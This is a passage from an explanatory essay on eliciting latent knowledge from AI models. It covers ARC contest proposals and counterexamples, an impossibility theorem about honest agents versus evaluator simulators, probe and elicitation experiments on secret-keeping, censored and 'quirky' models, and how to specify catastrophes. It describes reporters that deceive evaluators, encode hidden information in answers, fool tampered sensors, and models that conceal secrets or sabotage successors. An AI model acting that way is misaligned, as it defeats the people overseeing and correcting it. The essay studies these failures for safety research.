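One family of proposals would reward reporters for giving varied answers. A human simulator always gives the same answer for the same footage, whether or not the diamond is there, while a direct translator's answers vary more. But a reporter could earn the same reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the footage. No proposal of this kind received more than an honourable mention.

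Sixteen of the winning individuals and teams proposed a stricter test, in which the reporter's answers have to help a second AI do some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random stories wouldn't help. However, a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. Trainers could allow only yes or no answers and check them against each other, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts the footage doesn't settle. For example, it could invent details about the dark side of the moon and use them as a code. Questions about the moon can be left out, but the footage doesn't settle questions about tampering either, and trainers have to ask those.

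Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers be required to change smoothly. Suppose that in a series of robberies, a fake screen goes up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video no longer shows it moving. The robbery has hardly changed, yet the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, a small change inside the predictor can also represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" could mean that the diamond has gone, and a direct translator would also have to change its answer abruptly.

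Six winning entries penalised reporters for using too many of the predictor's activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an output. This penalty has the same weakness as the one in the digging example, because predicting what a viewer will believe may take fewer activations than working out what is true. Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to run thought experiments. Trainers would find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer "stolen", rerun the rest of the prediction, and check whether the other answers still made sense. But a bad reporter could use one part of the predictor as a signal. While that part looked normal, the reporter would simulate a person as usual. If the trainers' change altered that part, the reporter could interpret the alteration as a coded description of the thought experiment and simulate a person answering questions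 about it.

Three more winning entries propose training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. For the weakest predictor, honest translation may be the simplest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment. Many machine learning researchers similarly think that a model that is honest early in training will probably stay honest, because becoming dishonest would take a bigger change. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules, one predictor might track individual squares and another might track gliders, patterns that move across the grid. There may be no gradual path between the two. If translating from the new model is hard enough, adding a human simulator for that part would be simpler than extending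 the translator.

Other entrants wanted to add more sensors to the vault, including hidden ones, so that a reporter would have to predict what every sensor showed. The Alignment Research Center replies in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* that an AI might notice the sensors or infer from the owner's past actions where he put them. If the AI wasn't sure that a sensor existed, it could predict what that sensor would show.

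ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had also considered, and they converged more than it had expected. This suggests that there are fairly few simple ideas. Those ideas might still work in practice, because most of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating from the predictor. Nobody knew in 2022 whether that would be true of the models companies later built.

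### An impossibility theorem

Each of ARC's counterexamples defeats one strategy or family of strategies, but Friedl and colleagues prove a result about a whole class of strategies. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for the AI's decisions, and diamonds for the score that training tries to maximise. Arrows show causal influence, except that an arrow from a fact to a decision means that the AI can see the fact when it decides.

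In the diagram for the weather reporter, the AI sees the station's measurements and a question Q, and gives an answer D. The sunshine Y influences the measurements but isn't one of them, so no arrow runs from Y to D. The developers see the same measurements as the AI, so they can reward correct answers about the temperature but can't check answers about the sunshine. Therefore, no arrow runs from Y to the score U either.

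The developers may later use the AI in a hotter country. In the diagram, this raises the mean temperature from 10°C to 20°C and lowers the standard deviation from 5°C to 4°C. An agent is a rule that gives a policy, or way of answering, for every such change. It is robustly capable if each policy gets the best expected score possible for its change.

An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if the AI's own model of the world makes no other answer more probable, given what the AI can see. An honest answer can be false even when the information needed to get it right was available. Suppose a football referee's linesmen are always right, but he believes they have taken bribes. If he therefore ignores a correct report and disallows a good goal, his call is honest but false, because he is wrong about the linesmen. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful policies coincide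 if the AI's information is enough to determine the answer and the AI is capable enough to use it.

Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an honest agent reports only its best guess. If it gives a 40% probability that the diamond has been stolen, its honest answer is that the diamond is on the pedestal, though the owner would surely want to know about the 40%. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question can also ask for probabilities, and that their definition would then have to change.

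The main results use an additional node, E, for the evaluator, which may be a person or any other mechanism that checks answers. Training rewards the agent for matching E's best guess. An agent that always matches it is an evaluation simulator, and the human simulator is one kind.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, on some training distribution, the AI can see enough to know that the answer most likely to be true differs from the one the evaluator is most likely to give. For example, if raters accept every fake by one forger whose work the AI can recognise, the best-scoring answer is "genuine" even though the AI's own best guess is "fake". Random mistakes that the AI can't predict don't have this effect. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with one decision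 and one score, provided that the best policy depends on the distribution and that the answer doesn't affect the score through anything else in the world.

Christiano and colleagues had already suggested ways to reduce labelling errors. Trainers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and could train an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken. The researchers thought a reporter that needed 10,000 examples to learn to translate honestly could clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Under Theorem 5.1, even one predictable error matters, because a robustly capable agent gets the best possible score on every training distribution and so would exploit the error. Real training usually stops short of the best possible score, so a rare error may not affect what the model learns.

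Theorem 5.2 applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It has five conditions:

- Training covers only some of the distributions that could occur.
- The score rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is right on every training distribution.
- The evaluator is wrong on at least one distribution outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

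Under these conditions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two scoring rules. One gives a point for the answer most likely to be true, and the other gives a point for agreeing with the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same policies are best under both rules. On a distribution where the evaluator is wrong, the rules reward different answers. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce an agent that follows the second rule and is perfect in training but dishonest outside it.

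Suppose an engineer trains an AI to judge whether code is correct. She labels every piece of code in the training set correctly. The AI might learn either to recognise correct code or to predict her verdict, and nobody can tell which until it is given code with a bug too subtle for her to find.

### What the theorem excludes

The theorem depends heavily on its fifth condition. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Once the evaluation simulator is among the agents that do perfectly in training, it follows almost immediately that an indifferent strategy may produce it. The proof shows that the simulator is among them, however accurate the labels are. Their abstract states the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour. But the theorem doesn't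 cover such a strategy if the developers know that it favours honest agents.

The theorem also rules out only certainty, so a strategy could still produce an honest reporter in 999 training runs out of 1,000. When a catastrophe is at stake, the remaining run matters a great deal, because its reporter would vouch for every perfect fake. Suppose, more pessimistically, that half of all runs produce an honest reporter and that the runs are independent. If the owner trained ten reporters and let any one of them veto a plan, as Christiano and colleagues would do in an emergency, the chance that at least one was honest would be 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. But the runs would share their data and training procedure, so whatever led one to a simulator would probably affect the rest. Keeping only the reporters that agree with the majority would be worse than giving each a veto, since it could discard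 the only honest one. When contest entrants suggested requiring agreement, the Alignment Research Center replied that this could help only if some of the reporters were already direct translators.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the problem of ontology mismatch. This makes the impossibility result more worrying, because it holds even when both sides mean the same thing by "diamond". The same assumption makes the result about truthfulness less reassuring, because if the AI's model has no variable that corresponds to the question, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be, let alone that a more capable AI would give one.

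Developers could get around the theorem if they knew enough about the biases of training. Gradient descent doesn't choose at random among the models that fit the data, and it may strongly favour some kinds. If experiments showed that it reliably finds a direct translator under certain conditions, a strategy that met those conditions would no longer be indifferent. But ARC's counterexamples suggest that results from small models might be misleading about the large models that matter most. A bias towards simple models, for instance, would favour the translator when the predictor is small and could favour the simulator when it is large.

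The theorem may also not apply to methods that use a model's internals. An engineer could change the part of the predictor that represents the diamond, leave the predicted footage as it was, and see whether the reporter's answer changes. A direct translator's answer would change and a plain human simulator's wouldn't, even if they had agreed on every training question. Mechanistic anomaly detection would also examine what produced an answer, not only the answer. Friedl and colleagues hope that researchers will use interpretability to provide feedback during training. But training a reporter to pass the engineer's test may produce one that passes for the wrong reason, like the reporter that treated Demski's interventions as a code. The theorem doesn't rule out a test that avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how to find one.

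## What current methods recover from real models

Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not rule out methods that look inside a model, and researchers have tried many of them on language models. To score a method, they need to know the right answers and have good reason to think the model knows them too. So they ask questions people can already answer, and usually train the model to answer wrongly or withhold the answer.

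### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and outputs a score, such as how likely a statement is to be true.

Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results to get a score. For example, if the activations were 2, −1 and 0.5 and the weights were 0.5, 1 and 2, the score would be 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. To train a probe, researchers run the model on statements labelled true or false, record its activations, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until true statements score higher than false ones. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for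 true ones and uses the difference as the weights.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high AUROC means the activations contain enough information to separate the labelled statements. The probe might be using what the model represents as true, what most people believe, or what the model is about to say. All three are the same when the model answers correctly and people can check the answer.

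### Looking for truth without labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to train a probe with almost no labels. Each question is written in two versions, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No", and the probe is trained so that its probabilities for the two versions add up to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet this condition, so the loss also rewards confidence. If the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, a probe that gave 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no would do well, while one that gave 0.9 and 0.8 would be penalized because the probabilities add up to more than one.

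*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) recounts that CCS did better on ten language datasets than simply asking the model. It also recounts a criticism by Farquhar and colleagues (2023) that, if the prompt mentions a character's opinion, CCS may learn whether an answer agrees with the character instead of whether it is true.

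An opinion can be as consistent as the truth, since someone who agrees with "yes" will disagree with "no". The same problem arises with a human simulator. A viewer who is 99% sure that the diamond is in the vault should be 1% sure that it isn't, so her beliefs would pass the CCS test even if a fake had fooled her.

### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In addition problems, the error is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so a model prompted with "Bob" accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

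The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, which also had larger numbers. During training, the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could learn to report either. On Bob's questions, the two differed.

To calculate how much knowledge a probe recovered, Mallen and colleagues compared it with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to report Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained to report Alice's correct ones:

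share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On average the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between them. When the training questions weren't restricted to easy ones, it recovered 89%.

Probes on the middle layers did best. On later layers, they sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it was limited to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it could use all the questions, even though its main attraction is that it can learn from unlabelled questions. When the researchers varied the wording of the questions for one model, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the share for the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

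Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without finding the correct ones. They recorded the probes' usual outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question differed from them. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

The probes worked on Bob's questions without having been trained on them, which is encouraging. But the models had learned to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, so training had ensured that they could compute the correct answer and put it into words. The SmartVault's predictor gets no such training on perfect fakes. Bob's errors also follow simple rules, whereas a human simulator reproduces everything a person would infer from the footage.

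### A vault written in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, came closer to the SmartVault by turning it into thousands of short programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber take several actions, and then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector overwrites the code that reports the shine and the description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. All three measurements come back positive even though the diamond is gone.

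A language model learns to predict the measurements from the code, much as the SmartVault's predictor learns to forecast footage. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector that separates real diamonds from successful fakes. They have 5,000 trusted examples, made from simple actions that never fool the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted examples, every measurement is positive even though the diamond is gone, but these examples aren't labeled in the training data.

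One technique trains a probe to recognise tampering that only partly worked. If the shine looks right but the hardness doesn't, for example, something has probably interfered with the vault. The researchers hope that the probe will also detect tampering that fools all three measurements. Another technique edits the activations to remove information about whether every measurement was positive. A probe trained on the trusted examples then has to rely on something else, possibly information about the diamond itself.

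Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. According to the paper's text, none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but its summary table describes all four as close.

Results on the other three datasets were worse. One contains stories by the language model GPT-4 about an AI that must earn a profit and may deceive the auditor instead. Looking for disagreements worked best there but was far from perfect. A probe trained only on trusted stories did worse than random guessing, because it tended to rank the deceptions above the real profits. Another dataset contains computer functions that pass their tests without being correct, and no technique did much better than the baselines there.

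The story result suggests that the baseline strategy from ARC's report can fail, since the probe had correct labels for every trusted story and still generalised in the wrong direction. Looking for disagreements avoids this problem only if tampering sometimes fails, because a vault AI that always fooled every sensor would leave no failures to learn from. Roger and colleagues also wrote the vault's tricks by hand, so nobody knows how their techniques would handle tricks an AI found by searching.

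### From easy questions to hard ones

Canavan and colleagues tested several methods of this kind on data with difficulties they expect in real problems. Some methods are trained on easy labelled questions, and others use no labels. In one test, they trained a probe to detect truth using statements that compare the sizes of two numbers, then used it to judge solutions to maths problems.

In the first test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Many methods detected which solution the character agreed with instead of which was correct. In the second, the methods had to recognise malicious computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. The third mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably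 well on any of the tests, and combining several methods helped only partly.

The second test matters especially for catastrophes because nearly all the plans available for training will be harmless. If a method needs a balanced set of safe and catastrophic plans, nobody can build that set without already knowing which plans are catastrophic.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a more practical success. Its method searches for a set of the model's own labels that are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another, then trains the model on them. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human supervision. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. For ELK, however, the labels would have to be right when people are wrong.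 Widely shared misconceptions can also be consistent and predictable, so the search might find those instead.

### Secrets that a model could tell

Other researchers train models to keep secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created three kinds:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The side-constraint model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction says.
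- The user-gender model tailors its advice to a man or a woman but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model acts as the auditor. It has to guess the secret from the audited model's reply to a prompt and whatever a particular technique has extracted.

The best techniques relied on prompting. One starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and has the model finish the sentence. Another has the model write the user's next message, because the training to keep secrets may apply only when the model is speaking as the assistant. With direct requests for the secret, these techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the side-constraint and user-gender models.

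Techniques that used the model's internals helped less. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers try to work out what each one represents. Both gave the auditor useful clues about the same two models, but almost no technique worked on Taboo when the auditor asked directly. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the secret may not be represented in the activations.

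Success can also depend on how researchers plant the secret. Earlier in the year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had found both kinds of technique effective on a Taboo model (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). In a draft of the later paper, the internal techniques again did well on Taboo, but the researchers concluded that this success was unrealistic because they had fine-tuned the models on very little besides the secret, which skewed the activations towards it. In the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation.

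Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied censored models instead of planting secrets in models themselves. They used Qwen3, a family of Chinese language models trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, so they have evidently learned some of the facts. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, selected 100 that Qwen3 tended to answer inaccurately, and kept 90 of those for the test. They used another uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts for marking the answers.

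Three techniques most reliably made the answers more truthful: having the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects. Asking the censored model whether its own answer was false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated statements had similar accuracy and took less compute to run. None of the techniques eliminated false answers.

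These models learned their facts from text that people wrote, and can state them under the right conditions. Completing "My secret is" works because the model has learned not to say a particular sentence. When a human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, it is giving the answer that training rewarded, not withholding another one. The predictor's knowledge of the theft may never have been connected to language.

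### Language models that interpret activations

To make that connection, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is the closest existing equivalent of ARC's reporter. It starts as a copy of the model under study, and its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. The researchers record an activation vector v from the original model and add it to the oracle's own activation vector h at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

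h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. It learns from about a million examples, in which it must describe the original model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on the secret-keeping models, which the oracles hadn't been trained on. The oracles found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used model internals. On the side-constraint model, they scored 59%, compared with 52%. But the oracles often guess wrong, and because they haven't learned to express uncertainty, they give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

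An oracle may also succeed without using what the model knows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone. In the SmartVault, such an oracle might recover the planned actions and the footage, then say what a person would conclude from them. It would be a human simulator despite its access to the predictor's internals.

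Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning models on facts about 100 fictional people and then giving each model only a person's name. The answers weren't in the text, so an oracle couldn't find them by reconstructing it. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. The fine-tuned open models answered more than 80% correctly when asked directly.

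*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model, rather than a separate oracle, to disclose what the model knows. This personality has direct access to the model's internal states, but the trainers still need a way to tell whether its disclosures are true.

### Describing a better evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to answer honestly using flawed feedback. Each training prompt describes whoever is judging the answer, including that judge's faults. After training, the prompt describes a better judge than any the model has encountered. They hope the model has learned how answers depend on the judge and can work out what a better one would want.

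In the first experiment, a model learned from political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the article's viewpoint. At test time, the prompts asked for "unbiased" writing, and another AI judged whether the model treated opposing sides evenly.

In the second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's one-digit sum was right. If the user claimed that 3 + 4 = 8, the model got one point for rejecting the claim and s points for agreeing, where s was the judge's suggestibility. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing with a false claim earned more points than rejecting it whenever s was above 1. The test prompts described a judge whose suggestibility was zero.

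Harris and colleagues compared their method with training that used no descriptions and with training that used randomly shuffled ones.

| Result | No descriptions | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions | Before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed treatment | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Agreement with wrong sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

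The correct descriptions clearly helped, but in the first experiment the method undid only about half the damage from the biased articles. In the second experiment, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

Harris and colleagues present their method as a possible approach to ELK, but people can easily check their one-digit sums. For the SmartVault, the owner might describe a judge who knows everything that happens in the building. The model could then report what the predictor represents, or it could simulate a very well-informed person. As with ARC's patient observer, these responses would differ when the trick relied on something no person knows.

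### When nobody knows the answer

Researchers often define latent knowledge in ways that require them to know the answer first. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes to detect lies, and counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. People can't apply that definition to a plan they don't understand.

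A method is even less useful if it needs the correct answer as an input, as the one in *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does. It searches for features that distinguish the correct answer from the others, keeps those that make the model more likely to give that answer, and strengthens them. The paper claims that the method elicits the correct answer 84.7% of the time on average. The model does give that answer more often, but this is expected because the features were selected for that effect.

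The paper's definition of latent knowledge is also too weak. Under this definition, a model knows an answer if some linear score on its activations ranks that answer above the alternatives. With four possible answers and thousands of activations, whichever answer is chosen, some linear score will almost always rank it first, even if it is wrong.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. The six results in the main table average 83.4%. The average for CCS is 74.0%, but the text gives 78.5%. The paper also credits both ELK and CCS to Mallen and colleagues, who invented neither. Its results shouldn't count as evidence of progress on ELK until somebody reproduces them with a version of the method that doesn't need the answer.

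The better experiments hide the answers from the method and use them only to score it. Mallen and colleagues compare their design to "sandwiching", in which people who know less than the model supervise it and experts score the results. Such tests are a reasonable substitute for questions nobody can answer, and a method that fails them is unlikely to do better on those questions. Passing is weaker evidence, because a reporter that simulated the experts would get a perfect score by giving the answers they believe, and because the facts being tested already fit human concepts.

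Mallen and colleagues point out that an imperfect method could still be useful if its mistakes differ from those people make. If human reviewers miss 10% of catastrophic plans, a probe misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, only 2% of those plans get past both. Adding the probe could greatly improve an ordinary review process, but if a system considers 1,000 catastrophic plans in its lifetime, 20 would still get through.

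A catastrophe specification would therefore need to be far more accurate than any of these methods, and the experiments are too small to show that a method is accurate enough. Mallen and colleagues tested each probe on at most 1,000 questions. Even if a detector caught all of 1,000 randomly chosen catastrophic plans, its true miss rate could be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. To show that it missed fewer than one in a million, researchers would have to test it on about three million such plans without a miss, and they would need to know that each one was catastrophic.

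## From honest answers to a specification of catastrophe

To train a model never to do something, trainers need a way to tell when it has done it. A person could review each action, but might approve a plan without seeing what is wrong with it. Christiano and colleagues imagine AIs building a complicated factory in Tanzania that might be making tiny drones to kill everyone, in a world where nobody understands enough to check. If the reviewer's approval is the specification, training will reward an engineering assistant for building that factory as much as for building an ordinary one. A weaker AI reviewer might also miss the danger.

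An ideal judge would be an oracle that trainers could consult as often as they liked before deployment, about imaginary situations as well as real ones. After deployment there would be no time to consult it, and one catastrophic action would count as complete failure. A person could act as the oracle for a weak AI, but a powerful one would require a team of people and AIs more competent than the system they judged. The team would also need to learn what the system knew about its own actions, which an honest reporter would tell them.

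The oracle should return "catastrophic" only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation it could reasonably be expected to handle. If the oracle judged outcomes alone, no system could pass, because trainers who may imagine any situation can always imagine a thief who gets the diamond whatever the vault does. Opening the door to a masked man with a crowbar would count as catastrophic, but opening it to an impostor whom no sensor could tell from the owner would not. Penalising the vault for the impostor would train it never to open the door. In effect, C has to test whether an action would knowably lead to a catastrophe, and ELK suits this test well because it is meant to recover what the model knows.

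### Turning answers into a 0 or a 1

The vault's owner might begin by asking only whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and have C return 1 whenever the honest answer is no. C would then wrongly return 1 if the vault saved the diamond from a thief by dropping it through a trapdoor into a safe. It would wrongly return 0 if the vault pumped the air out of the room while a guard was inside, because the diamond would still be on its pedestal. So the owner changes the question to whether a thief gets the diamond, and adds another about whether anyone dies.

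He also needs to ask about the sensors. Christiano and colleagues list several ways that people could look safe on camera when they aren't. The recording might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The figures in view might be machines, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In every case, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way.

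The owner can therefore ask why the footage looks as it does, and keep asking about earlier causes. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch. Clearly nobody picked it from a plant, though it may be unclear whether it counts as a strawberry. If somebody claims to have picked it, the owner can ask where the plant came from, and so on back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual. As with the swapped chair, the reporter only has to reveal that the ordinary explanation is false.

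A simple way to combine the answers is to return 1 if any of them is bad. The table applies this rule to five plans.

| Plan | Does a thief get the diamond? | Does anyone die? | Does the camera show the real room? | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Drop the diamond into a safe | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| Pump out the air with a guard inside | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Play old footage while a thief is at work | Yes | No | No | 1 |
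| Take the diamond apart atom by atom and rebuild it | Unsure | No | Yes | 1, if C is cautious |

In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Requiring all three reduces false alarms, but a model could then keep C from returning 1 by making sure that one of them fails.

An honest reporter would often give probabilities, so the owner also needs a cut-off. Suppose a thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success each night even when the vault does everything right. A cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would reject every plan. A cut-off of 1 in 100 would allow a plan that raised the risk to 1 in 200 a night, and the owner would probably lose the diamond within a year. He could instead compare each plan with the safest available alternative and have C return 1 if the plan is, say, at least ten times as risky. The SmartVault's predictor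 can forecast the results of any sequence of actions, so he can ask the reporter about both plans.

"Unsure" may mean that the model can't predict what will happen, or that the question has no clear answer, as with the dismantled diamond. A reporter can leave such cases unresolved, but C has to return 0 or 1. If it returned 0, a deceptive model could avoid detection by choosing plans that the reporter couldn't classify. Returning 1 is safer, and it does little harm if the model can do the same job another way. Protecting the diamond, for instance, never requires taking it apart. But an assistant that designs new drugs may always be unsure about their long-term effects, and a C that returns 1 for every "unsure" could reject every useful suggestion.

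### Why narrow questions might be enough

Christiano and colleagues conclude that the question of how good an action's consequences are falls far outside the scope of narrow ELK. Asking the reporter directly whether an action is catastrophic would be simpler, but it is a similar question. A predictor may have to represent a theft to forecast the footage, but it doesn't have to represent how bad the theft is. It might do so only to predict what people will say about the theft, and the reporter would then answer as a human simulator would. Some judgments about the far future would also need concepts that nobody has yet, such as those for deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally.

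Narrow questions avoid these problems, but nobody can list every danger in advance. Christiano and colleagues would therefore ask what happens to people, and let those people judge the rest later. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock the owner's door. Each choice leads to a slightly different version of the owner tomorrow. The reporter tells today's owner which version has eaten, which has been hurt, and whether each is really as he appears. Today's owner then picks the version he would rather trust with later decisions. The AI predicts which version of the owner from the following day that person would pick, and so on through a long chain. The last person in the chain may understand things that today's owner can't, and the AI takes the action it predicts that person would like best.

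No step requires the reporter to answer questions about what is good. The AI mainly has to keep people safe and acquire resources and influence that they can use once they have decided what they want, so it doesn't need to predict the last person's opinions in detail. A catastrophe specification requires even less, because it doesn't have to rank good futures. C could return 1 for any action that breaks the chain by leaving people dead, imprisoned, or unable to make their own decisions.

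The argument assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy, even while their AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence, and that the people in the chain reason sensibly. Small mistakes could add up over many steps, but Christiano and colleagues answer that people already take this risk, since their daily choices affect who they become. That answer is less reassuring when a powerful AI has searched through thousands of possible tomorrows, because the search might have selected the best-looking one for its appearance. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a chosen delegate could be unusually likely to choose badly, and suggest that it may sometimes be better to delegate to a probability distribution over people.

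One researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) favours a modest version of this idea. The AI would keep its user safe according to the user's current preferences, help them learn about the world, and leave hard questions to their future self. The technical difficulty is to reward the AI for improving the world rather than for making its user easier to please. Christiano and colleagues propose that someone outside each predicted future evaluate it, so that the AI couldn't raise its score by manipulating the people inside. The ARC researcher thinks ARC's tools could train a model to behave this way if they work at all, but doesn't expect anyone to be able to test them for years.

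### Harms that the answers leave out

Suppose an assistant designs a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If the assistant doesn't know about this damage, an honest reporter can't mention it, so C returns 0. A specification built from ELK covers only the harms the model foresees, so people would still need ordinary scientific caution about harms it doesn't foresee.

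If the model knows about the ozone and people don't, C should catch the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher describes doing this by adding every fact the model learns during training to the program that estimates the model's chance of causing a catastrophe. Arguments from cryptography suggest that nobody could extract all these facts from the finished model, so the program would have to learn them during training. This is still a rough idea, and ARC doesn't yet have a good way to encode what a model has learned.

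Slow harms are difficult for a different reason. C judges one action at a time, and although one refrigerator does no noticeable damage to the ozone layer, a hundred million might. A model could also supply the parts of a weapon through fifty separate projects. The owner could ask about the combined effect of everything the model has done and expects to do, but one copy of the model might not know what the others were doing. The ARC researcher also counts indirect failures as catastrophic. For example, a model might sabotage the training of its successor without immediately hurting anyone, and the successor might later stage a coup.

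Manipulation can also be slow, as with the paperclip advertisement that narrow ELK wouldn't flag. For such cases, Christiano and colleagues propose comparing many possible futures. Suppose the man who watched that advertisement could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements that all seemed equally harmless to him. In 999 of the resulting futures, he thinks a life of making paperclips would be a waste. He can then distrust the one future in which he thinks otherwise, without knowing how its advertisement works.

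The same comparison could give the wrong answer if normal conditions were rare among the possible ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people gradually go mad in any atmosphere slightly different from their own. Most possible atmospheres would then drive people mad, so sanity would look like the result of manipulation. To prevent this, the AI could give extra weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. It would also have to answer questions about what would have happened if it, or somebody trying to manipulate the man, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a solution to narrow ELK would provide those answers.

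People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Some would include a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 mph on a residential street and hits a pedestrian, which ARC's definition excludes. A longer list of catastrophes makes it harder to find a useful model that avoids them all. Christiano and colleagues would leave most disputed questions to people in the future, but this isn't neutral, because it requires people to accept that AIs will mostly provide the basics while humanity decides. Someone who thinks a present practice is a moral disaster may not want to wait.

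### When the predictor stops tracking the diamond

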